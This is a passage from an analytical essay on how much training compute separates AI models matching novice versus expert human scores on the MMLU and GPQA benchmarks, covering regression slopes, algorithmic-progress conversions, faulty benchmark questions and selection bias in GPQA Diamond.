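The slope for the mixed set also depends on which models are included. A straight line through the 14 models in the GPQA table at or above 10^24 FLOP rises by only about 4 points per OOM. Without the two DeepSeek models, which have high scores and are at the low end of that compute range, the slope is 9. With all 20 models it is 11, mostly because some of the smallest models score below chance. Epoch AI's analysis also mentions later models that are not in this table, such as DeepSeek-R1, so its slope of 12 probably rests on a larger set. GPQA's 31-point gap between non-experts and experts is 2.6 OOMs wide at a slope of 12, 3.4 OOMs at a slope of 9 and nearly 8 OOMs at a slope of 4.

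The mixed set also counts one large training run twice, because Hermes 2 Theta Llama-3 70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3-70B. The table lists the run's compute as 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in one row and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the other.

### Errors that flatten the slope and errors that steepen it

Random errors in the compute estimates make the slope too shallow because they spread the same rise in score over a wider range of compute. The slope shrinks by roughly the fraction of the variance in estimated compute that comes from error. The compute estimates for the 14 GPQA models at or above 10^24 FLOP have a standard deviation of about 0.5 OOMs. If every estimate had a 90% interval as wide as GPT-4's, error would make up about a fifth of their variance. A true slope of 15 points per OOM would then appear as 12, and a true GPQA width of 2.1 OOMs would appear as 2.6. Random errors in the scores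 make the slope less precise but don't bias it.

The slope becomes too steep when the larger models on the curve are also newer. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen models show how strong this effect can be. Alibaba released three of them between February and September 2024, each with a longer training run than the last.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
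| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 19% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 58% |

Sixfold more compute cannot plausibly explain this whole gain, since the same increase adds 5 to 10 points within the Llama and Gemma families, and Alibaba also changed the training recipe between versions. Attributing the whole gain to compute would give a slope of 50 points per order of magnitude, three times Epoch AI's slope for the mixed set, and would put the compute levels at which models reach novice and expert scores far too close together.

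If the newest models are small, they bias the slope downward instead. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 raise the low-compute end of the GPQA curve, which reduces its slope from 9 points per order of magnitude of compute to 4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the net effect more broadly, combining 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model and regressing it on the natural logarithm of training compute. Within families, the ability score rose per unit of log compute by 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, an average of 0.168. Across all models with compute estimates, it rose by 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. This pooled slope is about 30% steeper than the family average, which they expected because better algorithms let later models reach the same ability with less compute. The pooled slope already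 includes any flattening from errors in the compute estimates, so in this data the steepening from newer models was the larger effect.

If the same 30% applied to GPQA Diamond, the slope at a fixed recipe would be about 9 points per OOM, and the width would be 3.4 OOMs instead of 2.6. The expert score would then take about 2,400 times as much compute as the novice score, rather than 380 times. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for a single benchmark, and 0.168 is an average of only three slopes from one developer. Still, a width based on a mixed set is more likely to be too small than too large.

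### Converting to effective compute

A fixed-recipe slope gives the width in effective compute directly, because algorithms do not change along the line. A mixed slope needs a conversion, which depends on how fast algorithms improve. For a model released T years after a reference date, with algorithms improving by a factor g each year:

log10(effective compute) = log10(training compute) + T × log10(g)

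Published values of g differ by more than a factor of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates it at about 3 for 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining (the main run on large amounts of text). Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6. They took the average family slope of 0.168 as the effect of compute, subtracted that effect from each frontier model's ability score, and found that the remainder rose by 0.297 a year. Their estimate is then exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

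The table also shows how many effective OOMs would correspond to one physical OOM if every model on the curve were among the largest of its time. This conversion uses Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Effective OOMs per physical OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.7 |
| Family slopes, frontier models (Ho and colleagues) | 6×, range 1–50× | 2.1 |
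| One slope for all models (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7–3.5× | 1.6–1.8 |
| Regression on compute and release date (Ho and colleagues) | 20×, interval 7–40× | 2.9 |
| Cheapest model at each level of ability (Ho and colleagues) | Median 10×, range 2–400× | 2.4 |
| Cheapest model at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2.7 or 3.5 |

The last row uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The median across ability levels is 16 and a weighted average is 60. These values are high because the method tracks the model trained with the least compute at each level, which measures how quickly other developers catch up with the pioneer. Unlike the pioneer, those developers know that the result is possible and can train on the pioneer's outputs. The method also selects for outliers, since a model whose compute has been underestimated can set the trend. Ho and colleagues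 point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the improvement would be 240-million-fold.

DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 illustrate the effect of the choice of g. DeepSeek-V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 and scored nine points higher. With g = 6, its 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 8 × 10^24 effective FLOP, still well short of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. At 12 points per OOM, matching the nine-point gap requires about 1.2 × 10^26 effective FLOP, or a g of about 60. This is one hand-picked pair, and DeepSeek was an unusually efficient developer. A yearly average can convert a whole curve tolerably well and still misplace an individual model by an OOM.

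Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise a deeper problem with using any single factor. The estimate for 2012 to 2023 implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient. When the team removed key innovations from that period one at a time in small training runs, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed less than another tenfold. Their experiments at different scales suggested that some algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones. Most of the 22,000-fold gain could therefore be real at the scale of frontier models but absent at small scale.

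This matters for a novice–expert width because its two ends lie at very different amounts of compute. If a new algorithm saves a factor of 3 near the novice crossing point and a factor of 10 near the expert one, the width narrows by half an OOM, whereas a uniform saving would leave it unchanged. Ho and colleagues also considered this possibility but had too little data to test it, so they assumed uniform savings. The multipliers of 1.6 to 3.5 are too high for Epoch AI's mixed curve, which includes many models that were small for their date. The 30% difference between pooled and family slopes is better evidence and gives a multiplier of about 1.3. Anyone who needs effective compute should use the fixed-recipe slope where possible and report g, with its range, wherever the calculation depends on it.

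### The upper end of the curve in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a public database of more than 3,700 models, but few of the recent leading models can be used as points on a compute curve. The first model in the data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either developers had stopped enlarging their runs at the old pace, or outsiders could not estimate the compute of the newer ones.

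A comparison with Grok 4 gives a rough estimate of 10^26 FLOP for GPT-5. Developers who release their models' parameters often publish enough information to apply the formula, but those models tend to be trained with much less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Llama 3.1-405B's total.

The points at the top of the curve therefore come mostly from one developer, xAI, which may not be typical. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. In Epoch AI's runs, Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, but the published slope predicts a gap of about 8 points for a fivefold difference in compute. The test's ceiling explains part of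 the shortfall, since both models score above 84%. Including both models flattens the upper end of the curve, while including only Grok 4 makes the expert crossing point depend more on xAI's training methods.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 also had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering and raises scores without a matching increase in pretraining compute. All but two of the models in Epoch AI's GPQA table predate reasoning training, and the highest-scoring model in the table with a compute estimate is Llama 3.1-405B, at 51%. Reaching the experts' 65% means extending the line by another 14 points. The expert crossing point is about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP if scores rise 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, 5.6 × 10^26 if they rise 12, and 3.3 × 10^26 if they rise 15. The non-experts' 34% is within the range of scores for models with compute estimates,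 so finding the novice crossing point doesn't require extending the line.

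## MMLU: crowd workers and an estimated expert score

Models have passed both human marks on MMLU, so its compute width can be estimated from past models. Hendrycks and colleagues published the test in September 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The model is usually given five solved questions from a subject and then a new one, and its answer is the letter it gives the highest probability.

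### Where 34.5% and 89.8% come from

The Mechanical Turk workers' 34.5% is a measured score, 9.5 points above what random guessing would score. Someone who knew the answer to one question in eight and guessed the rest would score about the same.

The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate, and nobody took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile on the real exams their questions came from, and made an educated guess where they lacked that figure. On the medical licensing exam, for example, a candidate at the 95th percentile answers about 87% of questions correctly.

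*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, lists the expert figure for each subject, and the list suggests that part of the estimate is guesswork. At least 42 of the 57 figures are multiples of five, and at least 27 are exactly 90%. Professional medicine (87%) and professional law (92%) look like exam results, but the 90% for virology, public relations and human aging looks like a default. Some pairs are also odd, such as 95% for abstract algebra but 85% for high-school mathematics.

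The 89.8% figure averages 57 subjects and assumes a strong candidate in each, so even with perfect exam data it would describe a panel of specialists rather than any one person. It also assumes candidates at the 95th percentile, whereas the novice score is an average. Matching the average licensed doctor or lawyer would take a lower score, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure for it.

### The novice crossing in the GPT-3 family

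OpenAI's GPT-3 is the most useful model family for locating the novice score, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested it at four sizes and only the largest beat the crowd workers. The table adds three later models. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, except GPT-4's, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score when it released the model in March 2023.

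| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 24.9% |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
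| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4% |

The three smaller GPT-3 models were guessing. The novice crossing therefore lies somewhere between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a range of more than one OOM with no model inside it. A straight line between the two ends reaches 34.5% at about 8 × 10^22. But the curve flattens near the guessing level, so it probably runs below that line and crosses later. An S-shaped curve allows for this:

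score = 25 + (L − 25) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, L is the highest attainable score, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the value of x at which the score is half of L. With L set to 100, the curve through GPT-3 Large and GPT-3 X-Large reaches 34.5% at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute of the full GPT-3. Because there are so few points, the compute at which the curve crosses the novice score can be estimated only as about 10^23 FLOP.

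The crossing does not depend much on the crowd workers' exact score. If they had scored 30%, the same curve would put it at 9 × 10^22, and if they had scored 40%, at 2.5 × 10^23. How the model is prepared matters about as much. GPT-3 scored 37.7% without the five solved examples, and 53.9% after fine-tuning (extra training on sample questions), according to the leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues keep. These two scores and the score with five examples all come from one pretraining run.

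### Gopher, Chinchilla and the jump at constant compute

Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the score rose by almost 24 points while compute rose by a factor of 1.9, a gain too large for compute alone to plausibly explain. Rae and colleagues credit Gopher's gains to its training text as well as its scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) then introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, trained on nearly five times as many tokens for about the same compute, and scored 7.6 points higher. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of training methods, the best ratio in the Chinchilla experiments was about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2 for GPT-3.

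The speed of this jump surprised forecasters too. In September 2021, a panel of competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher passed the earlier forecast in December 2021, and Chinchilla passed the later one in March 2022.

The models at the novice and expert ends of the curve were trained with different recipes, so a width measured from GPT-3's crossing underestimates the width for a fixed recipe. The 7.6-point gap between Gopher and Chinchilla gives a sense of how much. From Chinchilla to GPT-4 the score rises by about 12 points per OOM, and at that slope the gap is equivalent to a factor of four in compute.

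The developers also used different prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced each block of questions as multiple-choice questions about the subject, while Rae and colleagues told Gopher that "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" was answering the questions. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, warn that developers often produce MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, which makes them hard to compare, so a difference of a point or two between rows of the table may not be meaningful.

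Scores also differed widely between subjects. Gopher scored 84% on world religions but 24% on high-school mathematics, which is no better than guessing. It beat the smaller models of its family, which DeepMind trained on the same text, in 55 of the 57 subjects, all but high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. Chinchilla scored above 90% on US foreign policy, where the expert estimate is 90%. So the expert crossing in that subject was no higher than 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, when models were still more than 20 points short of the expert average. The objection to Davidson's use of single domains therefore applies on a small scale within MMLU, because the crossing points of its subjects lie far apart.

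### The expert crossing at 80%, 85% and 89.8%

GPT-4's 86.4% is the highest score in the table, so 80% and 85% are within the range of the data and 89.8% is above it. The crossings below come from the S-shaped curve through Chinchilla and GPT-4, again with L at 100. Each width is measured from the novice crossing of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Expert mark | Crossing point (FLOP) | Compute width | Ratio of expert to novice compute |
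|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 OOMs | about 30 |
| 85% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 OOMs | about 90 |
| 89.8% | 5.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 OOMs | about 350 |

Estimates of the expert score differ by less than ten points, but that difference changes the ratio by more than a factor of ten. The last 4.8 points take more compute than the five before them because the curve is flattening towards its ceiling. Starting from the straight-line novice crossing of 8 × 10^22 would add 0.3 OOMs to each width.

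The estimate of GPT-4's compute is the least reliable input. The ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval put the crossing for 85% at 6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the estimate "speculative", so the error could be larger. GPT-4 scored below 89.8%, so the data give only a lower bound on the compute needed to reach that score. How far beyond GPT-4 that crossing lies depends on how high the score ceiling is.

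### Faulty questions and the ceiling

The ceiling is below 100% because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts looked for unclear questions, garbled options, and questions with no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong official answer. Many faults came from copying the questions. In college chemistry, for instance, the extraction software sometimes split a question that ran over several lines, so its second half became option A and the original option D disappeared.

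They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The rate in their sample was above 9%, because the sample weights every subject equally and some of the subjects with the highest error rates have few questions. The 9% figure is the better guide for the human scores and for model scores such as Gopher's, which average the 57 subjects equally. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would therefore score about 91% on an equal-weight average and 93.5% on an average over all questions. Lucky guesses on the faulty questions might add a point or two.

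The experts found faults in 57% of the virology questions, and the official answer was wrong in about a third of all the virology questions. A virologist who answered every question correctly would therefore score at most about 67%, yet the estimated expert score for virology is 90%. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults.

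The expert figure has the same problem across the whole test, because real exams have carefully checked answers and MMLU's copies of their questions often do not. Suppose that experts would score 89.8% on sound questions and do no better than guess on faulty ones. With a share e of faulty questions, their score on MMLU would be

(1 − e) × 89.8 + e × 25

If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, this comes to 85.6%, and if 9% are faulty, it comes to 84.0%. An expert score of about 85% is therefore more defensible than 89.8% for the test as it stands, even before accounting for the choice of the 95th percentile.

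A mark near the ceiling also has no stable crossing point. Refitting the S-shaped curve through Chinchilla and GPT-4 with a lower ceiling gives these results:

| Ceiling L | Crossing for 85% (FLOP) | Crossing for 89.8% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| 93.5% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 91% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Below 89.8% | about the same | none |

Nobody knows the ceiling to within two points. Three of the annotators judged the same questions in five of the worst subjects, and their agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from perfect in formal logic to moderate in human sexuality (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A two-point uncertainty in the ceiling changes the compute at which the curve reaches 89.8% by a factor of almost three, but barely changes the compute at which it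 reaches 85%.

Models can also score above the ceiling by matching wrong answers in the official key. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the questions. A score in the mid-nineties on the original MMLU is therefore a reason to suspect leaked questions, rather than clear evidence of more knowledge.

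Gema and colleagues released their checked questions as MMLU-Redux, so researchers can exclude the faulty ones. MMLU-Pro, a harder test that other researchers built partly from MMLU's questions, removed some of the errors but kept others. The human scores for MMLU can't be reused for either benchmark. The crowd workers scored 34.5% on the original questions, including the faulty ones, and the 89.8% expert score is an estimate that nobody achieved on any particular set of questions. People would need to take a corrected benchmark to give it a human score.

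### MMLU after the expert mark

The date when models passed the expert score on MMLU depends on the prompt and on which expert score is used. In December 2023 Google claimed the first result above the estimated expert score of 89.8%, with 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. The model wrote out 32 chains of reasoning per question and gave the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With the standard five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Earlier that year, two independent developers had reported 89.0% with SmartGPT, an elaborate way of prompting GPT-4. If the expert score is set at 85% instead, GPT-4 had already passed it at its release in March 2023, without special prompting.

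Leading models have since clustered just above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) says that MMLU can therefore no longer measure the best models well, and gives this as a reason for building a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Because 6% to 9% of MMLU's questions are faulty, a one-point lead near the top could come from matching more of the wrong answers in the key.

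Some researchers still use the two human scores as reference points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses 34.5% for its "average human" and 89.8% for its "domain expert" on a scale that combines many benchmarks, and it dates the point when models passed the average human to December 2022. On MMLU alone, GPT-3 had passed the crowd workers more than two years earlier. Part of the difference arises because the Lab's lowest tier also includes other people, such as the screened workers who scored 88.4% on ScienceQA.

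The novice mark remains useful as a fixed low reference point for measuring how much less compute a newer recipe needs to match an untrained person on exam questions. It predates chatbots, it is far below the ceiling, and the GPT-3 family has three models below it and one above. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach it. UnifiedQA, a model trained further on other question sets, scored 38.5% in 2020 with 3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of GPT-3's number. A comparison of recipes at the novice mark therefore has to use base models under the same prompt, because otherwise gains from practice at answering questions could be mistaken for more efficient pretraining.

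## GPQA: specialists, other scientists and the compute between them

GPQA's human scores look like a firmer basis for a compute width than MMLU's, because both groups answered the GPQA questions, whereas on MMLU the novice score was measured and the expert score was an estimate. GPQA's scores still depend heavily on which questions are counted and whose answers were used to select them.

### How the questions and the human scores came about

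David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. They recruited people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, and asked them to write questions in their own subfields that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. A second expert in the subfield answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three non-experts then tried it. They could use any website but no chatbot, and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

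The non-experts were specialists in one of the other fields, so a chemist could be an expert on one question and a non-expert on another. The two groups therefore had about the same general education, and the gap between their scores mostly reflects knowledge of the subject.

Rein and colleagues estimated average pay at about $95 an hour, including bonuses. Validators, who checked the questions by answering them, earned more for correct answers. Question writers earned more when experts answered correctly and non-experts did not, so GPQA probably shows a wider gap between the two groups than an ordinary graduate exam would.

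The extended set is the complete collection. The main set leaves out questions that all three non-experts answered correctly and questions on which neither expert agreed with the writer. The Diamond set uses a stricter version of the same filter.

| Set | Questions | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | 65% | 34% |
| Main | 448 | 72% | 30% |
| Diamond | 198 | 81.2% | 21.9% |

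The scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for other scientists are from GPQA's extended set, but people often attribute them to the main or Diamond set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives them for the 448 main questions, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives them for the 198 Diamond questions. Epoch AI's slope on Diamond is 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, so the 16 points between 65% and the specialists' Diamond score of 81.2% correspond to 1.35 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 22.

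The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. This adjustment helps in judging the questions, because when an expert disagrees with the answer key, either the expert or the key is wrong. Up to 35% of the extended questions could be faulty based on the raw score, and up to 26% based on the adjusted score. However, 74% is too generous to the experts as a mark on a compute curve, because nobody discounts a model's careless errors.

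### Why Diamond's human scores are distorted

According to *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the model-benchmarking company Vals AI, Diamond contains the questions that the experts answered correctly but at most one of the three non-experts did. The human scores on Diamond come from the same answers used to select the questions. A question that the non-experts got wrong through bad luck was more likely to enter the set, and one that two of them guessed correctly was excluded.

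The rule alone prevents the non-experts from averaging more than 33.3% on Diamond, however much they know. Suppose, for illustration, that all the extended questions are equally hard and that each non-expert has an independent 34% chance of answering any of them. The chance that none of the three is right is 0.66^3, or 28.7%, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66^2, or 44.4%. On the questions that pass the filter, the non-experts' score is then

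(44.4 / 3) / (28.7 + 44.4) = 20%

If three non-specialists each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, keeping only the questions that at most one of them got right lowers their recorded score to 20%, although the questions are no harder. The actual figure is 21.9%, so selection could account for the whole drop. Selection also explains how educated people with web access scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, since three people guessing blindly would score 17% on the questions that survived the same filter.

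The filter raises the experts' score in the same way. Experts scored 81.2% on Diamond, so Rein and colleagues included some questions that an expert had missed, presumably where the expert accepted the answer afterwards. If both experts had to answer every question correctly, as Diamond is usually described, they would have scored 100%. The filter doesn't bias model scores in this way, because no model's answers decided which questions went into Diamond.

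Testing new experts avoids this problem, and OpenAI recruited some in 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason, and compared it with people with doctorates who had answered the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, the figure in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list, which is only about 5 points above the original experts' score on the extended set. The standard error for a score on 198 questions is about 3 points, so Diamond may be no easier for specialists than the extended set.

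OpenAI's baseline also has weaknesses. The announcement describes the group only as experts with PhDs, without giving their number, pay or time limit, and OpenAI wanted a score that its new model could beat. o1 scored 77.3%, above the new experts but below the original ones, so OpenAI's claim that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark depends on using its own recruits. That choice is defensible because the original experts' 81.2% is inflated. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), published six months earlier, put the experts at 60–80%, a range that covers 1.7 OOMs of compute.

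There seems to be no published Diamond score for a new group of non-experts, but OpenAI's result allows a rough estimate. The original experts scored 16.2 points higher on Diamond than on the extended set, while the new experts' Diamond score was only 4.7 points above that extended-set score, or 29% of the original rise. If the non-experts' 12-point fall shrank in the same proportion, a new group would score about 30%. The two biases may not be equally strong, but 30% is a more plausible novice score on Diamond than 21.9%.

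### The width under different pairs of scores

The table applies Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per OOM to several pairs of human scores.

| Novice score | Expert score | Compute width | Ratio of expert to novice compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (extended) | 65% (extended) | 2.6 OOMs | 380 |
| 34% (extended) | 74% (extended, clear mistakes discounted) | 3.3 OOMs | 2,200 |
| 21.9% (Diamond) | 69.7% (OpenAI's experts, Diamond) | 4.0 OOMs | 9,600 |
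| 21.9% (Diamond) | 81.2% (original experts, Diamond) | 4.9 OOMs | 87,000 |
| 30% (rough estimate for Diamond) | 69.7% (OpenAI's experts, Diamond) | 3.3 OOMs | 2,000 |

The choice of human scores changes the ratio by a factor of about 230. The first two rows mix question sets, but this may have little effect on the model curves, since GPT-4 scored about 39% on both the extended set and Diamond in Rein and colleagues' tests. However, one model's scores show only that the curves have similar heights at one point, and the width depends on their slopes.

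The third and fourth rows use a single question set but have a worse problem. A model that follows the answer format does not score below the guessing level, however little compute went into it, so its curve never crosses the novice score of 21.9%. The straight-line formula still produces a width because it extends the line below the guessing level.

The best estimate from these figures is 3.0 to 3.3 OOMs, which comes from pairing OpenAI's experts with a novice score between 30% and 34%. By this estimate, matching the specialists takes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times as much training compute as matching the other scientists. With the fixed-recipe slope of about 9 points per OOM, the same pairs give 4.0 to 4.4 OOMs.

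### The width in each field

The overall scores average over large differences between the three sciences. The table lists Rein and colleagues' human scores on the extended set alongside OpenAI's results for GPT-4o and o1 on Diamond.

| Field | Non-experts | Experts | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.2% | 66.7% | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| Physics | 32.5% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 31.4% | 72.0% | 40.2% | 64.7% |

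The gap between specialists and other scientists is 41 points in chemistry and about 24 in biology and physics. If models gained 12 points per OOM in every field, the gap would equal 3.4 OOMs of compute in chemistry and about 2 in the other two. Models probably gain at different rates in different fields, though, since the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 33 points in physics and 8 in biology. The biology figure is also unreliable because Diamond has only 19 biology questions.

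GPT-4o already scored slightly above the physics experts, while o1 was still 7 points below the chemistry experts. Physics accounted for o1's overall lead over human experts. These comparisons mix question sets, but new chemists would probably do at least as well on Diamond as on the extended set, so the mixing is unlikely to explain o1's shortfall in chemistry. The crossing points for the three fields are so far apart that the width for GPQA as a whole does not describe any single field well.

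### Where the curve crosses the novice score

Four of Meta's models in Epoch AI's data cover the part of the curve around and above the novice score.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

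A straight line between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B reaches 34% at about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That crossing point is imprecise. Five models with compute estimates scored within two points of 34%, and their training compute ranged from 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Gemma 2 9B to 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of about 50. Part of that spread comes from better algorithms, so a novice crossing point for GPQA should include the year of the models. The figure of 4 × 10^24 fits models from mid-2023 to mid-2024.

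The way a model is tested also affects how it compares with non-experts. GPT-4 scored 33% in Epoch AI's run, just below the non-experts. Anthropic's comparison table lists it at 35.7% on Diamond, a figure from Rein and colleagues' tests, and the best result Rein and colleagues got for it was 39%. Whether GPT-4 had passed the non-experts therefore depends on the version and the prompt. The six points between the lowest and highest results correspond to half an order of magnitude of compute.

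Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Anthropic found this variance very high on GPQA, so it averaged ten runs for Claude 3 Opus and shuffled the answer options in each. Each Diamond question is worth half a percentage point, which corresponds to about a 10% difference in compute, so a few lucky answers can move a crossing point by a third.

### Extending the curve to the expert score

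The crossing points below extend the line from Llama 3.1-405B's 51% at 12 points per OOM.

| Expert score | Distance beyond Llama 3.1-405B | Crossing point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (extended) | 14 points | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| 69.7% (OpenAI's experts) | 18.7 points | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 74% (clear mistakes discounted) | 23 points | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 81.2% (original experts on Diamond) | 30.2 points | 1.2 × 10^28 |

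A round figure of 10^27 FLOP is reasonable for the expert crossing, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve and the models it passes through. The S-shaped curve used for MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, reaches the expert score of 65% at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if it passes through Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B. Replacing Llama 3-70B with Llama 3.1-70B moves the crossing to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The two 70-billion-parameter models have the same estimated compute but score seven points apart, so a developer's improvements over three months change the expert crossing more than sixfold.

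The crossing points also give a narrower width than the formula. They are 3.9 × 10^24 and 5.6 × 10^26, a factor of about 140 apart, while the formula gives 380 for the same pair of scores. The Llama scores rise faster than 12 points per OOM, partly because the larger models are also newer, and this narrows the part of the width that lies inside the data.

The first model to reach the expert score was o1-preview, with 73.3% in OpenAI's own run, but it cannot be used to check where the curve through the Llama models crosses that score. Its training compute is secret, and its gain came largely from reasoning training, which the curve does not include. The crossing is the compute that a 2024 model without reasoning training would have needed to reach the expert score, and no developer is known to have trained such a model at 10^27 FLOP.

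Later models reached expert scores with much less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 76% with its reasoning mode off and 80% with it on, according to Vals AI. Its close predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about what the 2023–2024 models needed to match the non-experts, and less than a three-hundredth of the compute at which their extrapolated trend reaches the score of OpenAI's experts. Turning off the reasoning mode does not remove the effects of reasoning training, so the comparison exaggerates the gain in pretraining efficiency. It still shows that training methods can shift the compute needed to match experts by about as much as the whole gap between the novice and expert crossings.

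### Diamond scores in 2026

The best models now far exceed every version of the expert score. On 1 September 2026 Vals AI listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second at 95.20%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis has since recorded 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", though it credits the test with remarkable staying power.

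Vals AI lists 138 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning on or off. Of these, 96 score above OpenAI's experts, 65 score above the original experts on Diamond, and four score below the non-experts' 34%. Some small models score high. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 89%, while Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in 2024 with about the same number of parameters, scored 35% in Epoch AI's run.

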